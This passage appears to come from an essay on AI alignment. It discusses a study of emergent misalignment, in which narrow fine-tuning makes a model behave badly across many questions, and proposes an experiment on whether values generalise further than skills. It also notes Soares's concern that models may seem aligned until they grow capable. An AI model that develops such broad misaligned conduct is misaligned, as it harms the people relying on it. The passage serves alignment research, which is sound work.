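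Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to teach a model the narrow task without causing wider misalignment. They varied the training process, but found no strong examples of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. The misalignment was broad but varied between questions. Before the extra training, the model's internal activity after reading only the question helped predict how well aligned its answer would be once trained. Some of the bad behaviour may therefore come from tendencies the model already had, much as practice in mathematics can bring out stored skills.

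These experiments count against any version of the fourth premise in which values stay within the field where a model learned them. They also show that a model can become dangerous without learning new skills, since a small amount of narrow training can change how it uses the skills it already has. But they measure the spread of bad conduct, and good conduct may not spread as easily.

They also do not show whether skills or values spread further, because they do not compare the two. For a fair comparison, researchers could teach a model both in one field. For example, they could train it to diagnose heart disease more accurately and to admit when it is unsure, then measure how much its accuracy and its willingness to admit uncertainty change in law and engineering. If its accuracy in those fields rose by a tenth as much as in cardiology, and its willingness to admit uncertainty rose by half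 as much, this value would have spread further than the skill.

Such a result would probably not reassure Soares much, because he expects models to improve on measures of alignment until they become capable enough for the problem to appear. He acknowledges that this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now may see little new evidence before it is too late.
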